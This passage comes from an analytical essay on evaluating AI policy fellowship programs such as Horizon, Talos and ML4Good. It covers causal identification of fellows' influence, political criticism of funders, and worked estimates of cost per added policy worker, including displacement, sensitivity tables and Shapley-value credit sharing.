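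A larger output doesn't necessarily show the value of expertise, because a generalist fellow would also produce letters. Comparing offices that hosted technologists with offices that hosted fellows from other fields would help separate the effect of expertise from the effect of an extra staff member. The evaluator should also check what the office stopped doing. *Foxes in the Henhouse* (Hand 2019), a study of House members who hire their campaign staff, examines members' attention to different issues as well as their legislative effectiveness and chances of reelection. Applied to fellows, the attention measure would show whether offices that did more work on AI did less on, say, veterans' health care.

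The fellow who telephoned other offices shows a further difficulty. If a fellow improves the work of offices in the comparison group, the difference between the groups shrinks and the estimate is too low.

### Studies of people who change offices

Another approach follows a person from one office to another. Suppose a staffer moves from an office that produced 12 bills a year to one that produced six. Afterward the first office produces nine and the second eight. The first lost three bills and the second gained two, so the staffer seems to add two to three more bills a year than their replacement in the first office or their predecessor in the second.

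This assumes the move didn't coincide with other changes. A member planning a busy year may hire a strong staffer, and an ambitious staffer may leave a boss who is about to retire. If the second office's output was already rising before the staffer arrived, the estimate is too high.

The strongest quantitative evidence on individual officials comes from purchasing. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi 2023) studied 16 million public purchases in Russia and found that the individual officials and organizations in charge together accounted for 39 percent of the variation in prices paid for narrowly defined items. Those who paid less also spent better by other measures, so they were not simply buying inferior goods.

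The 39 percent includes the effects of both the official and the organization, but a fellow changes only who does the work. Suppose individuals account for half of it, about 20 percent. An official who is one standard deviation better than average, or better than about 84 percent of colleagues, would then change prices by √0.2, or about 0.45, standard deviations, which is a large effect for one person. But purchasing officials make decisions themselves, and the prices they pay can be measured, while a congressional fellow gives advice that others may ignore.

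Best and colleagues also found that a rule favoring domestic suppliers substantially improved purchasing, but only where ineffective officials applied it. A fellow who helps an agency carry out an AI rule may therefore matter as much as one who helps write it.

For congressional staff, the main evidence is Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), who used employment records from the House to find out which offices had shared senior staff. They used a model that can be written as

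y = ρWy + Xβ + ε

Here y is a list of members' outcomes, such as how effective each is at passing bills. W records which members are linked by a staffer who moved between their offices, and X holds members' other characteristics. If ρ is above zero, linked members resemble each other more than those characteristics would predict. Montgomery and Nyhan found this resemblance in both legislative effectiveness and voting. LegBranch's *Convincing evidence that congressional staff do, in fact, matter* attributes it to staff taking their skills to the new office and creating a link between the two.

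The result could also arise because offices hire from offices they already resemble. A member who wants to restrict chip exports will look for staff who have worked on that, and will probably find them in the offices of members who agree. The model removes this similarity only if X captures it. In the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, legislators who shared personal staff did not consistently vote more alike than others, and by some measures they voted less alike. The effect may depend on how much work legislators hand to staff, which varies greatly between Congress and state legislatures.

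Experience seems to matter as well as identity. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018) cites research by McCrain (2018) finding that House members with more experienced staff tended to do better at legislating. This is a correlation, and effective members may attract experienced people, but it suggests that a fellow who stays for five years could be worth more per year than one who leaves after one.

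Economists have begun to estimate what each House staffer adds to an office's output, although nobody records who wrote what. These estimates are noisy. If the true differences between staffers have a variance of 1 and the errors have a variance of 2, the estimates will have a variance of 3, and staffers will appear to differ far more than they do. A program that ranked its 35 fellows by their hosts' output would have the same problem, and the ranking would mostly reflect luck.

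### Tracing one law or rule

Comparing statistics across offices does little to test a program's claim of credit for a particular law. Researchers can instead study the single case with process tracing, a method from political science. They work out what evidence should exist if each explanation were true, then look for it.

Suppose the committee did change the testing clause in Ruth's bill, and an evaluator starts with a 30 percent belief (again an invented number) that her memo was the cause. The evaluator can check the memo's date and wording. If the memo caused the change, it almost certainly came before the revised draft, and it might share an unusual phrase with the new clause.

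| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the memo caused the change | Chance if it did not | Belief if found | Belief if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The memo is older than the revised draft | 98% | 50% | 46% | 2% |
| The clause repeats an unusual phrase from the memo | 40% | 2% | 90% | 21% |

The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule. The second column is divided by the third, the original odds (0.3 to 0.7) are multiplied by the result, and the new odds are converted back into a probability. The date is what political scientists call a hoop test, because failing it nearly rules the explanation out but passing it proves little. The phrase is a smoking gun, which is strong evidence if it turns up but leaves the question open if it doesn't. If the evaluator finds both, and they are independent, the probability that the explanation is right rises to 94 percent.

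Even then, the evaluator knows only that Ruth's memo changed the clause. Somebody else might have raised the problem a week later. To judge how likely that was, the evaluator should look at similar bills from offices without technical staff, at what outside groups had told the committee, and at whether anybody had already proposed the same wording.

This evidence is missing for the GAIN AI Act. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, introduced it in August 2025 to give US customers priority over foreign buyers for the most advanced chips, and it went into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published that November, reported that his office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill.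 An evaluator would want the fellow's dates and assignments, the successive drafts, and interviews with the staffer in charge and with outside groups that had sought such a rule. Banks's earlier record on China would be evidence for the rival explanation that he would have introduced the bill anyway. The fellow's presence in the office passes a hoop test, which means the fellow could have influenced the bill from inside, but it is weak evidence that the fellow did.

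Records of this kind are easier to get for agency rules. An agency publishes its proposal, the public's comments and its reasons for any changes. Evaluators can request other documents under the Freedom of Information Act, although agencies may withhold internal deliberations. The act doesn't cover Congress, so evaluators studying work there depend on what staff will share.

Contribution analysis is more suitable when many people worked on a policy over several years, as with the early discussions that ESRC's fellows joined. The evaluator writes down each step by which the program should lead to the outcome, then collects evidence for each step and for other likely influences. This evidence should include meeting notes, early option papers and interviews with officials who preferred a different policy. People who doubt the program's role should review the account before the evaluator revises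 it. The evaluator might conclude that fellows helped put an option on a department's list but had no part in choosing it. A numerical estimate would be falsely precise here.

Both methods mislead if the program picks the case. Fellows will have worked on many bills that failed, and the program will choose the one that passed. An evaluator can avoid this by drawing cases at random from everything the fellows worked on, or by starting from a set of enacted AI provisions and asking the staff who wrote them what had mattered, without mentioning the program. Open Philanthropy's surveys showed how much listing a name can change people's answers.

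### Whose priorities the fellows serve

The analysis so far assumes that a policy change is an improvement, which critics of Horizon and its funders dispute. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had such a fellow working on AI or a related issue (Lazzaro 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Critics feared that a network focused on long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate rules for technology companies. The arrangement is legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay fellows' salaries.

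Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner in 2025 that fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies in which their funder has a stake. The newspaper reported that Open Philanthropy had supplied Horizon's first $2.9 million and that Good Ventures, which the same donors run, gave $11.8 million in 2023. It also noted that two fellows who had worked on export controls received offers to stay in government.

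Horizon replied that "we do not take or advance particular policy positions", that its donors and fellows span the political spectrum, and that hosts decide what fellows work on. It says it turns away donors who seem to want particular policies and doesn't screen applicants for ideology. By the newspaper's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A person close to Horizon said some fellows doubt the case for export controls, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

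Neither case settles whether fellows tilt policy. The critics have shown who pays and where fellows work, but not that any office decided differently. Horizon's reply could be entirely true and fellows could still tilt policy. People worried about catastrophic risks from AI may be more likely to apply, and offices that share the worry may be more likely to choose them, without anyone giving instructions. A balance between parties doesn't answer this criticism either, since the worry exists in both.

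An evaluator could test for a tilt with the host-office comparison. Coders who don't know which offices had fellows would sort AI documents by subject. Suppose the share about long-term risks rises from 20 to 35 percent in host offices and from 20 to 25 percent in similar ones. The fellows then account for 10 percentage points of the rise in host offices. If TechCongress's fellows cause the same shift, technical knowledge may explain it better than the funder does. If only Horizon's fellows do, its selection of people or hosts is more likely the cause.

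Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed senior congressional staffers and found that they systematically misjudge what their constituents think. An office without a fellow may therefore already be departing from what voters want, and a new adviser could move it closer to their views or further from them.

The political argument has also changed direction since 2023, when the fear was that the fellows' concerns would spare AI companies from regulation. By September 2026, Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism, the movement critics associate with Horizon, as part of their case against regulating AI. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who called the movement's ideology "dangerous", and reports a worry that such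 attacks could break up emerging agreement on AI rules. If an association with the movement makes an office less willing to listen to a fellow, or to support a rule it would otherwise have backed, that lost influence is part of the program's effect.

### Reporting to readers who disagree

An evaluator can report the changes separately and let readers value them, without deciding whether export controls are good. Suppose an evaluation estimates that a cohort led its hosts to correct six technical errors in bills, add two new restrictions on AI companies, and hold one hearing on long-term risks instead of one on discrimination by AI systems. The table shows how three readers would value those changes, in arbitrary units.

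| Reader's main concern | Each error corrected | Each new restriction | The hearing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | +1 | +5 | +2 | 6 + 10 + 2 = 18 |
| Present harms from AI | +1 | +1 | −4 | 6 + 2 − 4 = 4 |
| Burdens on US companies | +1 | −5 | 0 | 6 − 10 + 0 = −4 |

All three readers can accept the same evaluation and still disagree about whether to fund the program. A single score would hide their disagreement, and so would a report that listed only corrected errors, the one kind of change all three like. The evaluator should choose the categories of change before seeing the results, preferably with help from someone who dislikes the program, because the program's staff may describe a contested restriction as a technical improvement.

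Stretton's objection doesn't fit in the table, because someone who thinks outside money should not pay for congressional staff will object even if every change is good. A better estimate of the effects won't change that. The evaluator can give such a reader a list of who paid each fellow, what the host disclosed, and which assignments involved policies the donor was also trying to influence.

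## Cost per added policy worker and shared credit

A funder can use these estimates to calculate the cost of one added policy worker. Talos is a good example because it publishes its budget, the size of its intake and the number of alumni who moved into the field. The calculation also needs two numbers that nobody has measured for Talos, so both are assumptions here.

### From budget to added worker

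Talos Network projects a budget of €2.5 million for 2026 and trains about 50 fellows a year.

| Group | Where the figure comes from | People out of 50 | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fellows | Talos | 50 | €50,000 |
| Moved into AI policy or safety (70%) | Talos, alumni from 2022 to 2025 | 35 | €71,000 |
| Would not have moved without Talos (70% − 40%) | 40% is assumed | 15 | €167,000 |
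| Added after displacement (half of those 15) | Half is assumed | 7.5 | €333,000 |

The third row subtracts the 20 fellows (40 percent of all 50) who would have been in the field anyway. An evaluator who surveys only alumni with policy jobs would instead subtract 40 percent of the 35 who moved, which leaves 21 people and a cost of only €119,000 per added worker.

The first two rows are less certain than they look, because the 70 percent describes earlier cohorts and the budget is planned spending. The budget also covers more than the 50 fellows, including a new program for people with ten or more years' experience. If that program costs €500,000 (another assumption), the fellowship costs €267,000 per added worker.

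An added worker who leaves after a year is worth less than one who stays for ten, so the cost per added role-year is a better basis for comparing programs. If the 7.5 added workers stay for four years on average, they add 30 role-years. If 30 of the 50 fellows get a six-month placement, 70 percent of them would otherwise not have been in policy during those months, and 20 percent of the placements displace someone, the placements add another 15 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 8.4 role-years. The total is 38.4 role-years, at about €65,000 each. If the added workers stay for only two years, the cost rises to €107,000 per role-year.

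### What €20,000 pays for

Talos tells donors that €20,000 funds one six-month junior placement. Dividing that by the 70 percent gives €29,000 per person who moves into the field, less than a tenth of the €333,000 above.

The €20,000 is the marginal cost of placing a fellow whom Talos has already recruited and trained. The €50,000 is the average cost per fellow, including staff, training and everything else. Talos also says that bringing one fellow to its Brussels summit costs €1,000. Even if all 50 fellows got a placement and a summit trip, the total would be €1.05 million, or 42 percent of the budget.

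The gap was wider in the 2025 appeal. Conrad put the annual budget at about $2.9 million for 35 to 40 new fellows, or $73,000 to $83,000 each, and the cost of one more placement at $18,000. At that price, the 17 think tank placements Talos had at the time would have cost $306,000, about a tenth of the budget.

A donor deciding whether Talos should exist needs the average cost, while one deciding whether to pay for an eleventh placement needs the marginal cost. The fellow who gets the extra placement would otherwise have had the training alone, so the marginal cost should be compared only with the benefit the placement adds to the training. If the placement raises the chance of a policy job from 55 to 70 percent (assumed), the cost is €20,000 ÷ 0.15 = €133,000 per additional person in a policy job. If half of those people displace someone, the cost is €267,000 per added worker, not far below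 the average.

The marginal cost can also rise. Ten more placements might need another coordinator, whose €60,000 salary would add €6,000 to the cost of each. Talos wants €200,000 from new donors, enough for ten junior placements, because some public institutions can't accept staff funded entirely by one American donor. If the money opens posts that would otherwise not exist, those placements may be worth more than usual. If the same fellows would have gone to think tanks on the existing donor's money, the new donors are paying to move them from think tanks to government. Talos says it is unclear whether government placements have more impact than think tank ones.

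A 12-month senior placement costs €50,000, 2.5 times as much as a junior one. To have the same cost per added worker, it has to add 0.1875 workers instead of 0.075. A career effect of 25 percentage points and a displacement rate of 25 percent would be enough. That seems achievable if experienced people are as scarce as employers report. Each senior worker may also be worth more than one junior worker. Talos calls the idea untested.

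### Which assumption matters most

Changing one input at a time shows how much each affects the €333,000 estimate. The range for the share who moved comes from the earlier bounds on Talos's alumni network, and the other ranges are assumptions.

| Input | Central value | Range | Cost per added worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per fellow | €50,000 | €40,000 to €60,000 | €267,000 to €400,000 |
| Share who moved | 70% | 75% to 58% | €286,000 to €556,000 |
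| Share who would have moved anyway | 40% | 20% to 55% | €200,000 to €667,000 |
| Displacement rate | 50% | 20% to 80% | €208,000 to €833,000 |

Displacement has the largest effect on the cost, mainly because its range is wide. Per percentage point, though, the share who would have moved anyway matters more. Raising that share from 40 to 50 percent increases the cost by half, while a ten-point rise in displacement increases it by a quarter. As the share approaches 70 percent, the career effect approaches zero and the cost grows without limit.

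Both may be wrong at once, so the next table combines three values of each, keeping the cost per fellow at €50,000 and the share who moved at 70 percent.

| Would have moved anyway | Displacement 20% | Displacement 50% | Displacement 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €125,000 | €200,000 | €500,000 |
| 40% | €208,000 | €333,000 | €833,000 |
| 55% | €417,000 | €667,000 | €1,667,000 |

If all nine combinations are equally likely, the program adds an average of 0.158 workers per fellow. The funder spends €50,000 per fellow in every case, so the relevant average for a funder is €50,000 ÷ 0.158, or about €316,000 per added worker. Averaging the nine costs per added worker instead gives €550,000, which puts too much weight on the cases where the program achieves little.

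The two inputs are probably also related. In a crowded job market, fewer people get in without help, so a smaller share would have moved anyway, but those who do get in are more likely to displace somebody. The extreme corners of the table are therefore less likely than they would be if the inputs were independent.

Comparing fellows with finalists would narrow the estimate of how many fellows would have moved into policy anyway, but one cohort is too small to help much. With a cohort of 35, the margin of error is 23 points, so a measured career effect of 30 points would be compatible with a cost per added policy worker from €189,000 to €1.4 million, even if the displacement rate were known to be 50 percent. Five such cohorts would cut the range to between €250,000 and €500,000. At 50 fellows a year, Talos will probably not have 175 alumni until its 2027 fellows finish.

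A lottery would also remove the worry about how staff chose the fellows. In *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions*, Athey and Palikot (2026) randomized admission to two oversubscribed programs that help women into technology jobs. After a year, the programs had raised employment in technology by 15 and 11 percentage points. If Talos had an effect of 15 points, its cost per added worker would double to €667,000.

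Displacement may take less work to study. If Talos asked the managers who hired 40 former fellows about the runner-up by phone, and their answers implied a displacement rate of 50 percent, the margin of error would be about 15 points. With the career effect fixed at 30 points, the cost per added policy worker would be between €256,000 and €476,000. Forty phone calls would therefore narrow the cost estimate about as much as several years of career records. Managers may overrate the person they chose, though, and more calls wouldn't correct that.

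A more precise estimate is useful only if it could change a decision. A funder willing to pay €2 million per added worker would support Talos at any estimate in the table, but one whose limit is €400,000 should want the phone calls made before the next grant.

### Forgone work, supervision and later salaries

The €333,000 figure is a special case of the formula for a fellow's effect, assuming that the fellow is exactly as good as the person she displaces and that her alternative work and his next job have zero value.

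If the fellow's alternative work is worth a fifth as much as a policy job, each career change adds 0.3 of a worker's output instead of 0.5, and the cost rises to €556,000. If the displaced person's next job is also counted, at 0.4 of a policy job, the output added returns to 0.5 and the cost to €333,000, so leaving out both adjustments is less misleading than leaving out only one.

A donor's cost per worker doesn't include the pay a fellow gives up, but an estimate of the cost to society should. An engineer who gives up €45,000 of salary for a €15,000 stipend loses €30,000 over six months, more than Talos spends on the placement. Counting both that loss and the full value of the work the engineer would otherwise have done would be partly double-counting, since pay is partly a measure of that value.

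Supervision is cheap unless supervisors are scarce. If a supervisor spends three hours a week on a fellow for 26 weeks and an hour costs €50, each placement costs the host €3,900 in supervision. Thirty placements cost €117,000, which adds about €16,000 to the cost per added worker. At a think tank that can't hire because nobody has time to manage new staff, an hour of a senior person's time may be worth five times their pay, which would raise that €16,000 to €78,000.

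Someone also has to pay the added workers after the fellowship. Arb Research, a research firm, made this point in an EA Forum assessment of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers to AI safety research into project teams with mentors. The donor gets the later work for free if a government or a company hires the new researcher, but if the same donor pays the salary, that money comes out of other projects. If donors with the same aims as Talos's funders pay half of its alumni's later salaries, at €60,000 a year, that adds €900,000 for the 30 later role-years and raises the cost per role-year from €65,000 to about €89,000. An alum who joins a ministry is therefore cheaper for these donors than one who joins a think tank they fund.

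### When two programs claim the same person

About a fifth of the alumni in Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* (139 of 647) did more than one fellowship, including 20 of the 62 from Talos. The true shares are probably higher, because people often leave less competitive fellowships off their profiles.

Clay found seven direct links between Talos and the fellowships of GovAI, an AI governance research organization. If those seven people all work in AI policy and both programs count them as successes, the programs' combined count for them is 14.

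One reader of the dataset did not find this overlap surprising, since some people may need one fellowship to change careers and others may need two. When someone needs two, the programs produce the career change together, and a funder has to decide how much each contributed. As an invented example, suppose 100 people could take a training course, a placement, both or neither.

| What the 100 people do | Working in policy later |
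|---|---|
| Neither | 20 |
| Course only | 30 |
| Placement only | 40 |
| Both | 70 |

A program's counterfactual credit is the number of people who would not be working in policy without it, assuming the other program continued. Without the course, the number in policy would fall from 70 to 40, so the course gets credit for 30 people. Without the placement, it would fall from 70 to 30, so the placement gets credit for 40. These credits add up to 70 people, which is 140 percent of the 50 that the two programs jointly added.

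The Shapley value avoids this by averaging what a program adds over every order in which the programs could have started. The course adds 10 people if it comes first (from 20 to 30) and 30 if it comes second (from 40 to 70), for an average of 20. The placement adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, for an average of 30. The two shares always add up to the joint effect, which here is 50 people.

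Counterfactual credits can also sum to less than the programs' combined impact. If 20 people would enter policy with neither program, 60 with either one alone, and 70 with both, then removing one program loses only 10 people. The two credits sum to 20, although the programs together added 50. Each program's Shapley value is 25. This shortfall may occur when two fellowships would accept the same applicants.

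Which measure a funder should use depends on which funding decisions are still open. Suppose an added policy worker is worth €100,000, the course costs €2.8 million and the placement costs €3.5 million. The course's funder takes the placement as given and expects €3.0 million of benefit for €2.8 million. The placement's funder takes the course as given and expects €4.0 million for €3.5 million. Both therefore pay, and together they spend €6.3 million to add 50 policy workers, a benefit of €5.0 million and a net loss of €1.3 million.

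The funders could have seen the problem from the Shapley values, which credit the programs with 20 and 30 people. Those people are worth €2.0 million and €3.0 million, in each case less than the program costs. But if the placement is certain to run, closing the course saves €2.8 million and loses €3.0 million in value, and counterfactual credit is the right measure for that decision. Funders who can talk to each other should first work out whether the two programs together are worth their combined cost, then whether dropping either one would be an improvement.

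The Shapley value needs much more data because it uses the outcome for every combination of programs. Two programs have four combinations, three have eight, and the nine fellowships in Clay's dataset have 512, most of which nobody has tried. Adding a university group, a mentor or the host to the calculation also usually changes the credit left for the programs, and there is no rule for deciding whom to include.

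A rough correction is more practical. Suppose 5 of the 15 people whose careers Talos changed also needed another fellowship, and Talos gets half the credit for those 5. Talos is then credited with 12.5 added workers instead of 15, and the cost per added worker rises from €333,000 to €400,000. Changing either of the two main assumptions can affect the cost more than this.

### How funders and programs calculate it

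The largest recent set of such estimates comes from Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026). It describes grants totaling $13,075,301 to 28 organizations, chosen from 474 applications, that help people into work the funder considers high-impact. Fellowships and structured placements received most of the money. The most common kind of grant went to career advising and fellowship programs in the effective altruism movement. Coefficient Giving judged these grants by how many career transitions each could produce per dollar.

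That measure is the inverse of cost per person. Using the figures above, Talos produces 14 transitions per €1 million if every alum in the field counts, 6 after removing those who would have moved anyway, and 3 after also adjusting for displacement. Coefficient Giving's announcement doesn't specify which of these counts it uses.

It then values the results in money, with a modeled average return, weighted by grant size, of roughly $5,500 of social benefit per dollar spent. If a program with that return spends $100,000 per transition, each transition must be worth $550 million. A global health official who redirects a large budget toward cheap, life-saving treatment might conceivably be worth that much. For AI policy, the value would depend mostly on how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much one more official can reduce the risk.

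Job training programs can value their results more directly, through participants' earnings. According to Abt Global's *APHSA Economic Mobility & Well-Being Conference 2026*, participants in the US program Year Up earned $8,251 (30 percent) more than a control group in the seventh year. A policy worker's salary is a much weaker measure of what the work is worth.

A weighted mean can also hide large differences. One $1 million grant with a return of 50,000 and $9 million of grants with a return of 550 would together average about 5,500. Choosing the best applicants from a long list also pushes the estimates up. If every program truly returned 1,000 and each estimate was randomly half or double that, every program that cleared a bar of 1,500 would have an estimate of 2,000.

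Coefficient Giving calls its numbers early and uncertain. They cover about 85 percent of the recommended funding, and applicants varied widely in how they tracked outcomes, so the funder is considering a project to set clearer standards. *Going Bigger* (2026), the strategy Coefficient Giving published that March, lists how to value different types of career shift as an open question. It also gives a return of about 5 for the funder's grants to organizations that raise money for charities. That figure counts dollars moved to charities, adjusted for quality and for what donors would have given anyway, so it can't be compared with 5,500.

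These models are hard to check because the money will often be spent before anyone knows whether people stayed. Coefficient Giving expected most of the careers grants to last one or two years and not to be renewable by default. One of the 28 grants may help because it funds work to measure the ODI Fellowship's long-term effects on fellows' careers and host institutions. The fellowship places early-career economists in the governments of low- and middle-income countries.

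Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp gives more detail about its calculation. Of 101 past participants, 21 published AI research for the first time after the camp. Arb excluded those with earlier research experience, which left eight people who had plausibly changed direction, and estimated a conversion rate of 5 to 10 percent. With 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, the cost is between $6,000 and $60,000 per new researcher.

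Most of that tenfold range comes from the budget, but the conversion rate could also be lower. In Arb's survey, 4 of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If those four were the only ones of the 249 participants who changed direction, the rate is 1.6 percent and the cost is $37,000 to $187,000. Arb deducted nothing for displacement because it assumed that the field was short of researchers, so its figures correspond to the €167,000 in the Talos calculation, not the €333,000. Even that comparison is imperfect, because a short research camp and a paid policy placement come at different stages of a career, and the camp's graduates may need a later program before anyone hires them.

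ML4Good runs short AI safety bootcamps. According to its program director, who posts as jack s, it had used its impact assessment only in a funding application until the audit of 17 talent programs prompted it to publish. The cost per outcome includes staff and overheads, and ML4Good extrapolated from alumni who answered its survey to those who didn't. It chose its outcome measures before the survey but after the cohorts ran. Without a comparison group, the assessment can't show how many careers the bootcamps changed.

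A bootcamp costs about €30,000 on average and takes around 20 people, or about €1,500 per participant. If it brings one person into the field who would not otherwise have entered, the cost per career changed is €30,000. If it brings in three, the cost is €10,000 each. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £709,496 over two years for the bootcamps, so donors have good reason to ask which estimate is closer to the truth.

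ML4Good plans to add a comparison group with its next cohort and is better placed to do so than most policy programs. It runs around 12 bootcamps a year, interviews about 40 people for each, and admits about half of them. That gives roughly 240 people in each group per year, more than the 167 per group needed to detect a 15-point effect in a lottery. Because staff choose whom to admit, the comparison would probably overstate the program's effect, but within a couple of years ML4Good would still have a more informative estimate than Talos could get from its own cohorts.
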